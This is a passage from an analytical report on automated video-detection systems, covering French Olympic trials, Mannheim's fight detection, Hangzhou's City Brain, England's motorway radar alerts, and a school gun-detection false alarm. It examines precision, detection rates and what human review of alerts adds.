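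Each user chose the events it wanted to detect. RATP and SNCF chose people in closed zones, overcrowding, sudden crowd movements and abandoned objects. The Paris police left out abandoned objects because they thought detecting them would be of little use in the street, but they tried detecting fires and people or vehicles going the wrong way. Only Cannes tried detecting guns, because Wintics did not think its own gun detection was good enough to offer.

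People checked the alerts before anyone responded. At RATP, staff in a separate room opened each alert and contacted the security control room only if something seemed wrong. The control room then decided whether to send anyone. The alert didn't mark the part of the image that had triggered it, so staff who received an "abandoned object" alert had to search the image of a busy concourse to find the object. RATP would have liked the software to mark it, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without a hint.

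### How staff scored the alerts

If the software flags a suitcase that has stood alone for a minute while its owner waits just outside the camera's view, it has followed its settings, but nobody has abandoned the suitcase. The Comité d'évaluation thought one could reasonably count such an alert as correct, since an operator would want to look. It took a similar view of alerts about maintenance workers in closed zones.

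Each user therefore set its own rules for relevance. SNCF counted an abandoned object as relevant if staff couldn't see what was inside it or if it was dangerous in itself, so closed rubbish bags and gas cylinders qualified but buckets and brooms didn't. RATP's count of relevant alerts matches the number that its staff passed on to the security control room, which is a stricter test.

One event could also produce many alerts. RATP set the software to wait only 30 seconds before sending another alert of the same kind from the same camera, because a longer pause might have hidden something important on a crowded network. A track worker who stayed in view for ten minutes could generate about twenty correct alerts, so RATP's 1,222 correct alerts about closed zones may represent far fewer people.

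Nobody knows what share of real events the software caught. To find out, people would have had to watch the same feeds and note everything the software missed. The evaluators asked several times for this check on at least a sample, but only some users did it, and only occasionally. The evaluators would also have liked staff to leave a bag on a platform or walk into a closed zone and see whether an alert followed.

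SNCF compared the alerts with the incidents its control room had recorded and found none that the software should have caught but missed. This is mildly reassuring, but the records would not include an incident that neither the software nor a person noticed. SNCF also looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it.

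The Paris police made no such checks until the evaluators visited Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue. The software had detected two police patrols in a closed area there, and the evaluators asked whether there had been any others. The police checked and found no others. This check, based on only two events, is the closest the published results come to a detection rate.

### Results by event

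The table gives the main counts. A dash means that the evaluators published no figure for relevant alerts.

| Event | User and period | Correct | False | Precision | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a closed zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Person in a closed zone | SNCF, six events | 660 | 233 | 74% | – |
| Too many people | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
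| Too many people | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | 90% | – |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 102 | 168 | 38% | 21 |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | 57% | – |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 100% | – |

The software did fairly well when it only had to find a person in a zone, count people or spot someone walking the wrong way. A precision of 79 per cent is far higher than the previous section's estimate for a whole city, because these cameras were few, carefully chosen and often indoors, and the events were common, such as people stepping over the yellow line on a platform.

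The software detected abandoned objects poorly. Of SNCF's 270 alerts, 168 were false alarms, including 94 caused by station furniture and 35 by things like reflections, puddles and changes in light. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment. The other 21, about one in thirteen of all alerts, concerned objects worth checking.

SNCF also stated that more than 80 per cent of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which doesn't fit its own totals. False alarms about objects made up 17 per cent of those alerts, and the figures for closed zones imply that at least another 5 per cent were false.

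Some of the high scores reflect cautious settings. Users often set overcrowding alerts to trigger only when about ten or more people were packed together at over five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. Such settings reduce false alarms but may also miss real events, which were not counted.

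### Falls, fires and guns

The worst results came from events where an unreviewed alert would be most tempting, because someone might be hurt.

The Paris police tested fall detection while setting up the software, but dropped it before the operational phase because the software flagged any object of about the right size as a person on the ground. In Cannes, it flagged the pavement as a person lying down. It also did not reliably distinguish people who had fallen from people who had lain down on purpose. Wintics said these limits were known when the contract was awarded, and the interior ministry had thought falls worth testing anyway.

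Both products falsely detected fires in car lights, the flashing beacons of emergency vehicles, illuminated signs, and reflections from fountains at sunrise or sunset. The four correct fire alerts in the table seem like a good result only because there were so few alerts of any kind.

Gun detection improved during the year. At the Cannes film festival in May, people set off gun alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, and the software missed some police officers' pistols, especially those held close to the body. By the Christmas market in December, with better camera positions and settings, it detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. It also detected toy pistols and still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns.

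Police don't need to respond when the software detects a soldier's rifle, which counts as a correct detection, or a toy pistol, which counts as a false alarm. In the Cannes trial, officers went to check only one alert, which was for a blunt katana (a Japanese sword) that somebody at the Christmas market's funfair had won at a stall.

### One alert every 30 seconds

The trial went worst during the festival. In 13 days, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, about one every 30 seconds, day and night. Officers handled 25,639 of them and did not get to the other 11,555. None of the alerts they handled required an officer at the scene. Everyone the software detected in closed zones was a security guard from the festival hall.

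The officers called the system discouraging, and the town's first assessment was very negative. Later in the year Cannes raised the alert thresholds, chose its cameras more carefully and worked more closely with Videtics. False alarms fell enough for officers to keep up, although the evaluators published no comparable count. But during the Nice–Cannes marathon the software had the direction of travel reversed, and Videtics fixed this too late for the race. At a music awards ceremony, some detection zones were in the wrong place because of poor coordination with the organisers.

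### Why the software went wrong

Much of the trouble arose because a camera flattens a station into two dimensions. The head and shoulders of a passenger standing safely on the platform can overlap the tracks in the image, so if a technician draws the closed zone around the tracks, the software will raise an alert about that passenger. A smaller zone avoids this but may miss someone sitting on the platform edge, who is in danger. At SNCF, the software at first made a similar mistake, treating people getting on and off trains as people on the tracks.

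Users often mount cameras high to protect them from theft and damage, but people then look small and the software makes more mistakes. The Paris police found that the software had trouble counting tightly packed crowds from high up. Cameras that were too close were no better for counting, because they didn't capture whole bodies. The software generally worked better in corridors and other enclosed spaces than outdoors.

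A dense crowd could hide someone who had entered a detection zone. The software also sometimes reported a bag as abandoned because it failed to detect the owner, who was sitting down, had their legs behind the luggage or wore clothes close in colour to the floor or wall. Worse, it sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, including homeless people, for objects. Failing to report a bag that someone had abandoned was probably more dangerous than a false report. As the law intended, the software couldn't tell people apart, so if a man left a bag and a stranger stopped beside it, it might treat the stranger as the owner and raise no alert.

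Users had set up many of the cameras in fine weather, and had to switch some off for a while when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics. The software worked less well at night, even with infrared. At Vaires-sur-Marne, it mistook animals, insects and windblown branches for intruders. Some temporary cameras sent their video over the mobile network, which could not always carry enough images per second for the software to work properly.

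More preparation would have reduced some of these problems. Users had about four months before the Games, and the rules tied testing to particular events, so the Paris police had to calibrate at concerts and trade fairs lasting less than three days. Cannes had four days to calibrate before its festival. SNCF usually took nearly two weeks. Two thirds of its alerts during calibration were false (437 of 662), compared with about four in ten once the system was in use. This suggests that calibration helps a lot, although it can't resolve cases where a fallen man looks the same as a sleeping one.

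### Few alerts led to action

The evaluators called the number of interventions the software led to "extremely low" given the money and equipment involved. They counted one by the Paris police, at Vaires-sur-Marne, and seven by SNCF. Six of the SNCF interventions concerned people in closed zones. The other concerned an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where staff set up a cordon and brought in a dog team.

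RATP says that 62 operational interventions were based directly on alerts. The evaluators describe the same 62 as cases that staff passed to the security control room, a few of which led to someone going to the scene. The Paris police found that 55 of their 431 alerts during the Paralympics had been useful and had allowed the control room to act. Acting did not necessarily involve sending anyone, and in most cases someone might have noticed the problem without the alert.

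A few of the interventions probably mattered a lot. At the Gare du Nord, an SNCF operator responded to an alert about a person on the Eurostar tracks who had crawled under the front of a train. Police caught the person further along. An accident there could have killed someone and stopped trains between Paris and London for hours during the Olympics. One such success could justify many false alarms about puddles, provided that someone can dismiss each one in a few seconds without leaving their desk.

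### The case for more time

The users reasonably attributed the low numbers to the many police, soldiers, railway staff and volunteers present during the Games, who would have noticed most incidents themselves. At one stadium, the police pointed a detection camera at a side entrance where officers were already checking everyone who came in. SNCF deliberately kept the software out of stations near the Stade de France because they were full of staff, and used it in quieter ones.

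Automated detection was more useful where there were few people to watch a large area but enough to respond to an alert. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the police used it to cover the far bank of the river, which was closed to the public and had no permanent patrol. Officers on bicycles could get there quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they arrived. RATP said it had halved the time its teams took to respond after an alert, but the evaluators give no times in minutes.

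SNCF also argued that a check in the control room can be useful even if nobody goes to the scene. It sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year. If staff see an object early, they have a better chance of finding its owner nearby and avoiding the cordon and the delays. By that reasoning, even the 21 relevant objects at the Olympics might be a useful result.

Most of the staff wanted to continue, including five of SNCF's six video operators. One of them said the false alarms didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. But an officer at the Paris police called the software "perhaps the future, not the present". SNCF's operators had volunteered for the trial, so they may have been easier to please than people assigned to it.

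A Sénat report found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software or dropping it, and an Assemblée nationale report also concluded that it was too early to judge. That was fair for overcrowding and crowd movements, which rarely occurred during the trials, but there was clearer evidence that the software performed badly on falls and fires.

### Mannheim's fight detector

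Mannheim is testing the harder task of recognising movements that suggest a crime, such as hitting, kicking and falling. The detectives' union, the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, welcomed the project in *Intelligente Videoüberwachung an Kriminalitätsbrennpunkten in Mannheim gestartet* (2018), which gives its start date as 3 December 2018.

The Fraunhofer IOSB, a public research institute, develops the software. Like the skeleton-based detectors in the previous section, it reduces each person to a stick figure and classifies how the limbs move. *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* (Schwarzbeck, 2025) lists blows, kicks, shoves and chokeholds among the software's main targets. The software also has to recognise walking, dancing, staggering and hugging, so that it can tell ordinary behaviour from violence. When it detects a suspicious movement, an alarm sounds in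 the police control room, and a window next to the live picture shows the scene with a yellow box around it. An officer then decides whether to respond.

AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* describes the system reporting hugs to the police. Two stick figures with their arms around each other look much the same whether the people are hugging or fighting. Transport for London had a similar problem in a year-long test at Willesden Green station, where passengers set off aggression alerts several times just by raising an arm.

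Real fights are too rare to provide enough training material, so Mannheim's police officers stage them. They have made 2,000 short films and plan 10,000, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (Kurz, 2026), a critical commentary for the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org. Kurz doubts that officers who kick each other on cue move like people in a real brawl. This worry is reasonable because the French software had a lot of trouble with scenes unlike its training images. One advantage of staged films is that the makers know exactly when each punch lands and can label it.

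### What Mannheim has published

After almost eight years, Mannheim still has no published precision or detection rate and no independent evaluation. Kurz reports that the police would not say how many alerts the software raised in 2025 or how well it works when something blocks the view, though they have an anecdote about a scene it detected through a bush.

The only available error figure is hard to interpret. The police said the system raised false alarms every day and that they wanted to improve a daily error rate "still in the lower double-digit range". Kurz takes this to mean a percentage. If 10 to 20 per cent of alerts were false, precision would be 80 to 90 per cent, which would be remarkably high for detecting fights on open streets.

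It could also mean, say, 10 to 30 false alarms a day. In August 2026 the software was analysing 59 of Mannheim's 72 cameras, so each camera would raise a false alarm every two to six days. If the software judges each camera's video once every ten seconds, as the previous section assumed, that is one error in roughly 17,000 to 51,000 judgements. An officer could easily handle that many false alarms, and the error rate would be much better than the benchmark results. It would still be about 20 to 60 times too high for the hypothetical city that wanted half its alerts to be correct.

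Neither reading gives any information about missed fights. The state's interior ministry expects a conclusive evaluation at the start of 2027, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Evaluation of video surveillance in Mannheim not until 2027*.

### Other German cities did not wait

Hamburg tried the Mannheim software for three months in 2023 on the Hansaplatz, a square near its main station. The software identified eleven incidents that mattered to police, including a dangerous assault, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*. That is about one every eight days, which could be excellent or poor depending on how many alerts officers had to open to find them and how many fights took place. The city's interior ministry considered the software's benefit proven, but Kurz points out that Hamburg's police evaluate their own trials. The city has been using the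 software again since September 2025.

According to Schwarzbeck's *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (2026), Berlin followed in late October 2026 with about 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Kreuzberg. A man sleeps on a mattress there, and the article notes that the software will have to register him whenever he lies down. If the software looks for people on the ground, it faces the problem that both French products failed to solve.

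*Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that Berlin trains its software on AI-generated videos and on data from the people it films. Generated videos are cheap to make and can show any kind of violence, but nobody has established that generated people punch the way real people do. Data from the square should help more, because it shows the light, crowds and camera angles where the software will be used. However, it also makes passers-by part of the training material, which the French trial avoided.

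Hesse has already changed its law to allow this kind of detection. In Baden-Württemberg, Mannheim's state, the governing parties agreed in May 2026 to a pilot, in Mannheim and two other cities, that would add facial recognition, according to *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist* (Schwarzbeck, 2026). They agreed to this well before the evaluation was due.

### If every alert had gone to a patrol

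The last column uses the French figures to estimate how much patrol time unreviewed alerts would have taken, assuming 20 minutes per alert as in the earlier example.

| User and period | Alerts | Outcome after a human check | Patrol time without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 14 passed to the control room | 695 hours |
| SNCF, Olympics | 989 | 3 interventions | 330 hours |
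| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | None needed an officer on the spot | 12,398 hours |

To respond to every alert separately, Cannes would have needed about 40 patrols working round the clock for the whole festival. The real number would have been lower, since many alerts must have concerned the same scene and one patrol could have dealt with several. But even if only one alert in ten had needed a separate trip, responding would have occupied four patrols round the clock for 13 days.

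In RATP's closed zones, the system's precision was 79 per cent, but only 11 of its 1,546 alerts were relevant. If *p* in the formula given earlier is the share of correct alerts, sending alerts directly, without a human check, is worthwhile when the time saved at a real event is worth more than about a quarter of the harm of a false alarm. If *p* is the share of relevant alerts, the time saved has to be worth about 140 times the harm of a wasted response. Heavy staffing at the Games kept the number of relevant alerts down, so this factor is too pessimistic for an ordinary month, but with ten times as many relevant alerts it would still be 13.

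A force that relied on the published precision would therefore get the decision badly wrong. It needs to know how often a response would have been useful, which only people who have looked at the images can judge. Mannheim's police presumably have this information for fights, because an officer decides on every alert that reaches the control room. Without waiting for 2027, they could publish how many alerts officers dismissed and how many they acted on.

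When the French software correctly detected people in closed zones, they were often people who worked there, who are the most likely to be there. It detected RATP's own staff in the company's tunnels, security guards at the Cannes festival and police patrols at Vaires-sur-Marne. Most trips to check on them would have wasted time but done little harm. The alerts about soldiers at the Christmas market are more worrying, because an officer told only that the software had detected a gun in a crowd would arrive expecting an attack.

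## Detecting road accidents automatically

Accidents probably suit full automation better than crimes do, at least on fast roads. Many of the correct alerts in the French trial were useless because the people in closed zones were working there. A car stopped in a motorway lane has far fewer harmless explanations. It endangers people whether it has crashed, broken down or run out of petrol, so nobody has to guess what the driver intended. The first response can also be an electronic sign instead of a police officer. Detecting crashes is harder on city streets, where software has to distinguish them from cars that stop all day to park, turn or wait.

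### From tracks to a crash

Software can look for crashes without having learned from videos of them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Training-free Monocular 3D Event Detection System for Traffic Surveillance*, start with tracked objects, as the rule-based systems described earlier do, but also work out where each vehicle is on the road:

1. The software converts positions in the image into metres on the ground. For this it needs the camera's position, angle and lens settings. If nobody recorded them, a technician can mark two sets of parallel lines in the picture, one at right angles to the other, and the software calculates the geometry from the points where each set appears to meet.
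2. From a short run of positions, the software estimates each vehicle's speed and how fast that speed is changing.
3. It reports a vehicle as stopping if the vehicle was moving, slowed down sharply enough for long enough, and ended up almost still.

To find collisions, the software assumes that each vehicle will keep its present speed and direction for a moment. If a vehicle is at (*x*, *y*) and moving at (*v*ₓ, *v*ᵧ) metres a second, then *s* seconds later it should be at

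(*x* + *v*ₓ*s*, *y* + *v*ᵧ*s*)

The software predicts the outlines of vehicles and treats an overlap between them as a collision, because two real vehicles can't occupy the same space. For example, if a car doing 30 metres a second is 12 metres behind a stationary van, a prediction half a second ahead puts the front of the car three metres inside the van.

A good value of *s* is hard to choose. Predicting two seconds ahead would flag many drivers who are about to brake or change lane. Predicting only a few hundredths of a second ahead would avoid this, but would require accurate tracks at the moment of impact, when tracking tends to fail.

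On 160 minutes of outdoor footage, the software missed 68 per cent of the vehicles that stopped. It also raised 0.12 false alarms a minute for stopping vehicles, or about 170 a day from one camera. A competing system that had learned from examples missed every stopping vehicle. Yu and colleagues attribute quite a few of the errors to the detection and tracking steps, which better software would improve. They show sample clips of collisions but give no error rate for them. The clips came from a collection of crash videos, so they can't show how often the software would report a crash in ordinary traffic.

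### How road authorities measure detection

The detection rate means the same on roads as elsewhere. Time to detection is the seconds between the event, such as a car stopping, and the alert. It matters more on a motorway than in most places because the next car may be only seconds away.

The false alarm rate has more than one meaning. Yu and colleagues count false alarms per minute of video. England's motorway operator reports false alerts as a share of all alerts, so a rate of 5 per cent means a precision of 95 per cent. The earlier calculation about rare events used a third measure, the rate per judgement. A buyer who confuses these measures could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

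### Hangzhou's City Brain

The best-known attempt to find accidents by video across a whole city is City Brain, which the technology company Alibaba built for Hangzhou in eastern China. CNN (2019) reported that it combines video from junctions with location data from cars and buses, and controls more than 1,000 traffic signals. According to TechNode (2018), a deputy chief of the provincial police said it could raise over 110 kinds of alert automatically and that more than 200 traffic police could respond to emergencies through it. It is unclear whether anyone looked at the video before those officers received an alert.

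Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain*, a page for potential customers, claims that the system identified incidents in central Hangzhou with over 92 per cent accuracy, that daily accident reports increased and that response times fell. The 92 per cent could be the share of alerts that were correct, the share of accidents that the software found, or the share of clips that it labelled correctly. If it is the share of clips, accuracy can be nearly perfect even when most alerts are false, as in the hypothetical month with 50 cameras. The increase in accident reports would be an improvement if the extra accidents were real and nobody had phoned about them, but the company doesn't break the figure down.

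Alibaba Cloud also says that emergency vehicles in one district arrived seven minutes sooner, which halved their response time. City Brain can turn traffic lights green for emergency vehicles, so the improvement might come entirely from that rather than from detecting accidents. CNN reports that Hangzhou dropped from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities, but this might also have causes other than accident detection.

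Nobody outside the company seems to have published a measurement of how well City Brain detects accidents. The system's developers wrote the 2019 technical paper *City brain*. Lin and Wang drew on interviews with ten local officials and three scholars for *Urban management in authoritarian China*, but they studied how the authorities use the system for law enforcement. City Brain's published figures can't justify sending police to unreviewed alerts, though the system may well find accidents quickly.

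A separate video system on Hangzhou's ring expressway finds accidents within two to five minutes, according to Yicai Global's *China's Hangzhou Uses AI to Improve Road Safety Along Busy Ring Expressway*. It detects more than 700 events a day, including congestion and parking in the emergency lane, with accuracy above 90 per cent. These figures also come from the supplier. If accuracy means precision here, operators would get at most about 70 false alerts a day, or one every 20 minutes, which a control room could easily check. An alert after two minutes would be soon enough to help an ambulance crew, though the next driver would need a warning sooner than that.

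Video detection should be easier in tunnels than on open roads, since the lighting is constant and the French software generally worked better in enclosed spaces. But headlights, which are common in tunnels, caused false fire alerts in the French trial.

### England's automatic warning signs

England has much better figures, though for radar instead of video. Radar measures distance and speed directly, so the software doesn't have to infer them from a flat picture, and darkness doesn't matter. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, uses it on stretches where the hard shoulder has become a traffic lane and a driver who breaks down may have nowhere to go. ORR's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022), from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes what happens when a vehicle stops:

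1. The radar system sends an alert to a control room.
2. Signs before that point automatically show "Report of obstruction".
3. An operator looks at the road through a camera and classifies the alert.
4. If a vehicle is blocking a lane, the operator closes the lane by hand with a red X and sends a traffic officer.

Drivers therefore see an unreviewed warning, while closing a lane or sending someone requires a human check. The regulator has published these national results:

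| | Required | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% | 86% | 85% |
| Alerts that were false | Under 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detection | 20 seconds | 47.6 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Stretches tested | – | 17 | 12 | 25 |

National Highways gets these results by comparing the alerts with a day of camera footage from each stretch, noting every vehicle that stopped. The French evaluators kept asking for this check, and it gives England a real detection rate.

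The system performed badly in 2022, when National Highways had just finished installing it ahead of schedule. Some faults produced hundreds of alerts in a short time and overwhelmed operators. ORR reported in 2023 that, after a software fix, the system detected 91 to 97 per cent of stopped vehicles on three stretches of road, and 1 to 10 per cent of its alerts were false. But Highways Magazine, a trade publication, found that one in four installations still failed to meet the core requirements when National Highways retested them that year, and that one detected only 66 per cent of stopped vehicles. *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* (Ames, 2025) reported that a third of the systems tested in 2024 missed the minimum detection rate.

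The latest results are in ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). In the 2025 tests, the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, and 88 per cent of those detections came within 20 seconds. About three quarters of all stopped vehicles therefore triggered an alert within the time National Highways considers acceptable. On one stretch of the M1 the average detection time was 47.5 seconds, although only 16 vehicles stopped there during the test.

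The low share of false alerts is less certain than it looks, because the official rate leaves out alerts that reviewers couldn't verify from the footage. On 19 of the 25 stretches, the radar raised 3,129 alerts during the tests. Reviewers confirmed 977, found 60 to be false and couldn't verify the other 2,092. The share of false alerts on these stretches was therefore between about 2 per cent, if all the unverified alerts were genuine, and 69 per cent, if none were. Some probably were genuine, because an alert can go unverified when the footage doesn't show when a stop began or ended.

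A change in how false alerts are counted may also explain part of the improvement since 2022. National Highways said the early tests had counted some alerts as false when a vehicle had stopped but needed no help, for example because it soon drove off.

### What a wrong alert costs

A warning sign can be worth showing even if most alerts are false. By the formula given earlier, at the 2022 precision of about 25 per cent, an unreviewed warning is justified if the time saved at a real event is worth more than three times the harm of a false alarm. A false alarm on a sign mostly just makes some drivers slow down unnecessarily.

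The benefit of skipping human review can be large because checking takes time. National Highways wanted operators to classify 95 per cent of alerts within 90 seconds, but in the summer of 2022 they managed fewer than 70 per cent. The BBC's *How a fatal crash happened on a smart motorway* describes a Nissan that broke down in the outside lane of the M4 in March 2022. Thirty-five cars passed within inches of it in six minutes. At that rate, about nine would pass during a 90-second check.

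National Highways estimated in 2022 that a system meeting its requirements would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8 per cent. That estimate covers the whole service, including operators and traffic officers, so it doesn't show how much the automatic sign contributes.

Automation is harder to justify for ambulances than for road signs. Sending an ambulance to a crash that didn't happen usually takes up some of the crew's time, but if it was the only ambulance nearby, someone having a heart attack may wait longer. A city could reduce this risk by sending the ambulance at once and having an operator check the camera during the drive and call it back if there was no crash.

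An unnecessary armed response can kill someone. Officers who arrive expecting a gunman may have only seconds to decide whether a dark object is a weapon. The student with the crisps was handcuffed but could have been shot.

How much harm a false accident alert does depends on the response, however, and the response to some crime alerts could be equally mild. A false alert about a suspected break-in would do little harm if it only switched on a floodlight. On the motorway, automation becomes riskier when the response goes beyond a warning. Closing a lane by mistake would push fast traffic into the remaining lanes and, because cameras enforce the red X, could also lead to penalties for drivers who had done nothing dangerous. National Highways therefore has good reason to leave lane closures to an operator.

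### False warnings and silent failures

Each false warning does little harm, but the harm adds up. In 2022 ORR warned that false warnings could reduce drivers' and operators' confidence in the system and eventually cause staff to miss real alerts. If half the drivers who used to slow down stop doing so, the next correct warning does about half as much good. ORR did not measure this loss of confidence, but three in four alerts were counted as false, so many drivers must have passed a warning and found a clear road. A proper count of the unverified alerts would therefore be useful.

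Missed vehicles are the other problem. At a detection rate of 85 per cent, about one stopped vehicle in seven triggers no alert, so someone has to notice and report it. People may not do so if they think the system already has. In September 2018, Nargis Begum's car lost power on the M1, and another car hit it 16 minutes later and killed her. In *Nargis Begum*, the coroner (Mundy, 2022) found that 153 drivers had passed the stationary car without reporting it. One had talked to his passenger about phoning but assumed that the motorway's cameras would detect the car.

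Others underestimate how much the system covers. *Kevin O'Reilly* (Serrano, 2025), another coroner's report, concerns a man whose car ran out of petrol on the M6 in June 2023 and was hit by a lorry. The inquest accepted that motorways of this type "were not monitored", although National Highways had finished installing radar on all of them nine months before the crash.

In the M4 case, a network error had stopped the radar from passing on alerts five days before the Nissan broke down, according to Hello Rayo's *M4 smart motorway alerts malfunctioned for days before fatal crash, court hears*. National Highways had known about the fault since the first day. A van driver passed under 14 gantries without a warning before he hit the car and killed Pulvinder Dhillon, a passenger. The driver's lawyer told the court that people had phoned the police about the car, but that call handlers had not told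 the motorway control room. The jury still convicted the driver of causing death by careless driving.

Drivers cannot tell from a blank sign whether the road is clear or the radar has failed. In 2025 the radar was available 98.7 per cent of the time, so an average stretch of road was without it for nearly five days that year. The message signs were available only about 90 per cent of the time, so some correct alerts would have produced no warning.

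When National Highways knows a system has failed, it lowers speed limits and sends out patrols. It did both in April 2025, during a three-and-a-half-hour outage that initially affected every motorway camera except those in two tunnels. Operators can't check a radar alert without cameras, so the automatic warning may be the only one drivers get until a patrol arrives. A city that sent crash alerts straight to its emergency services would need a similar plan, and a way to check whether its detectors are working when no alerts arrive.

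## What a human check adds, and how it fails

In 2025, a school camera system mistook a teenager's crisps for a gun. At least five people looked at the images before armed officers arrived, and three of them had correctly decided that there was no gun.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was eating Doritos. The county's schools use software from the security company Omnilert, which searches video from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at what the software flags and forward anything that seems to be a gun. The school district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and some other staff also receive the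 alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives these times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The district received the alert from Omnilert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
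| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the crisp packet, he told The Baltimore Banner.

It was easy for the principal to miss the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, but the cancellation came in a separate text. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose report The Baltimore Banner covered that November, found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook it. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

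Omnilert's staff checked the image and mistakenly thought it showed a gun. A company spokesman said afterwards that most people would still think so, but Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The district's reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes. The first officer arrived 17 minutes later, so there was plenty of time to stop the response, but the cancellation didn't reach the people who could have stopped it.

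The police already had the information. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the county police, and one police representative had helped cancel it. But the principal's call started a second report, which apparently had no link to the cancelled alert. It also described a person with a weapon, although the software had flagged only an object.

The district's policy was to check alerts before sending them to police, but it also sent unconfirmed alerts to principals, who could phone an officer themselves. Anyone who received a copy got the alert before it was checked and a cancellation later if it was false.

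The inspector general found no bias in the software, which detects objects without using race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no one can determine by reviewing the software.

Four students, including Allen, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them. In the complaint, they also accuse officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district had a protocol, but the inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody could produce attendance records.

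### How many alerts the reviewers stopped

Kenwood also gives some idea of how much a human check filters out on an ordinary day. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district required a call to police. So of every 2,500 flagged objects, about 100 reached the district and fewer than one required a call to police.

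Some of the filtering may be automatic, since the reviewers see only alerts above a set threshold. Even so, if police had gone to everything the software flagged, they would have made thousands of unnecessary armed responses for every few that were needed.

The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures don't show this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

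The figures don't include guns that the software missed or that reviewers wrongly dismissed. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. If that is right, reviewers would have had no alert to check.

### Thirty-six million burglar alarms

Police have dealt with unreviewed alerts from burglar alarms for much longer. When a sensor goes off, the monitoring company usually phones the owner. If nobody answers, or the person who answers gives the wrong code, the company calls the police. The phone call screens out alarms that owners set off themselves, but the company can't use it to tell a burglar from a helium balloon drifting past a motion detector in an empty house, because nobody answers in either case.

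American police responded to about 36 million alarm activations in 2002, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, according to *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Between 94 and 98 per cent were false. Each response took about 20 minutes, usually for two officers, and false alarms made up between 10 and 25 per cent of all calls to police. People caused many of them by mistyping codes, leaving windows open or letting pets roam.

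Police responded by giving alarms a low priority. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that they took 40 minutes on average to arrive in Salt Lake City, Utah, and about two and a half hours in southern California. It also cites a study of Californian cities in which 16,000 alarm responses led to eight arrests. These figures seriously weaken the argument that skipping a check saves time, because sending an alert a minute sooner helps little if police have learned to wait an hour before responding.

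### What happened when cities required a check

Salt Lake City first tried permits, warnings, fines and suspensions, which had only a modest effect, according to the police department's account for the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001). From December 2000, police went to a burglar alarm only if an eyewitness, often a private guard, had confirmed a problem. A guard who found a broken window could get a high-priority police response. Private response companies typically arrive within 6 to 15 minutes, so the guard and the police together could reach a burglary sooner than police alone had before.

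Dozens of North American communities have adopted this policy, known as verified response. Blackstone and colleagues obtained figures from eight:

| City | Year adopted | Fall in false alarms reported to police after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 2004 | 97% |
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 2000 | 92% |
| Burien, Washington | 2004 | 89% |
| Dallas, Texas | 2006 | 45% (after one year) |
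| Breckenridge, Colorado | 2004 | 24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 2004 | 16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 2004 | 8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2004 | 7% |

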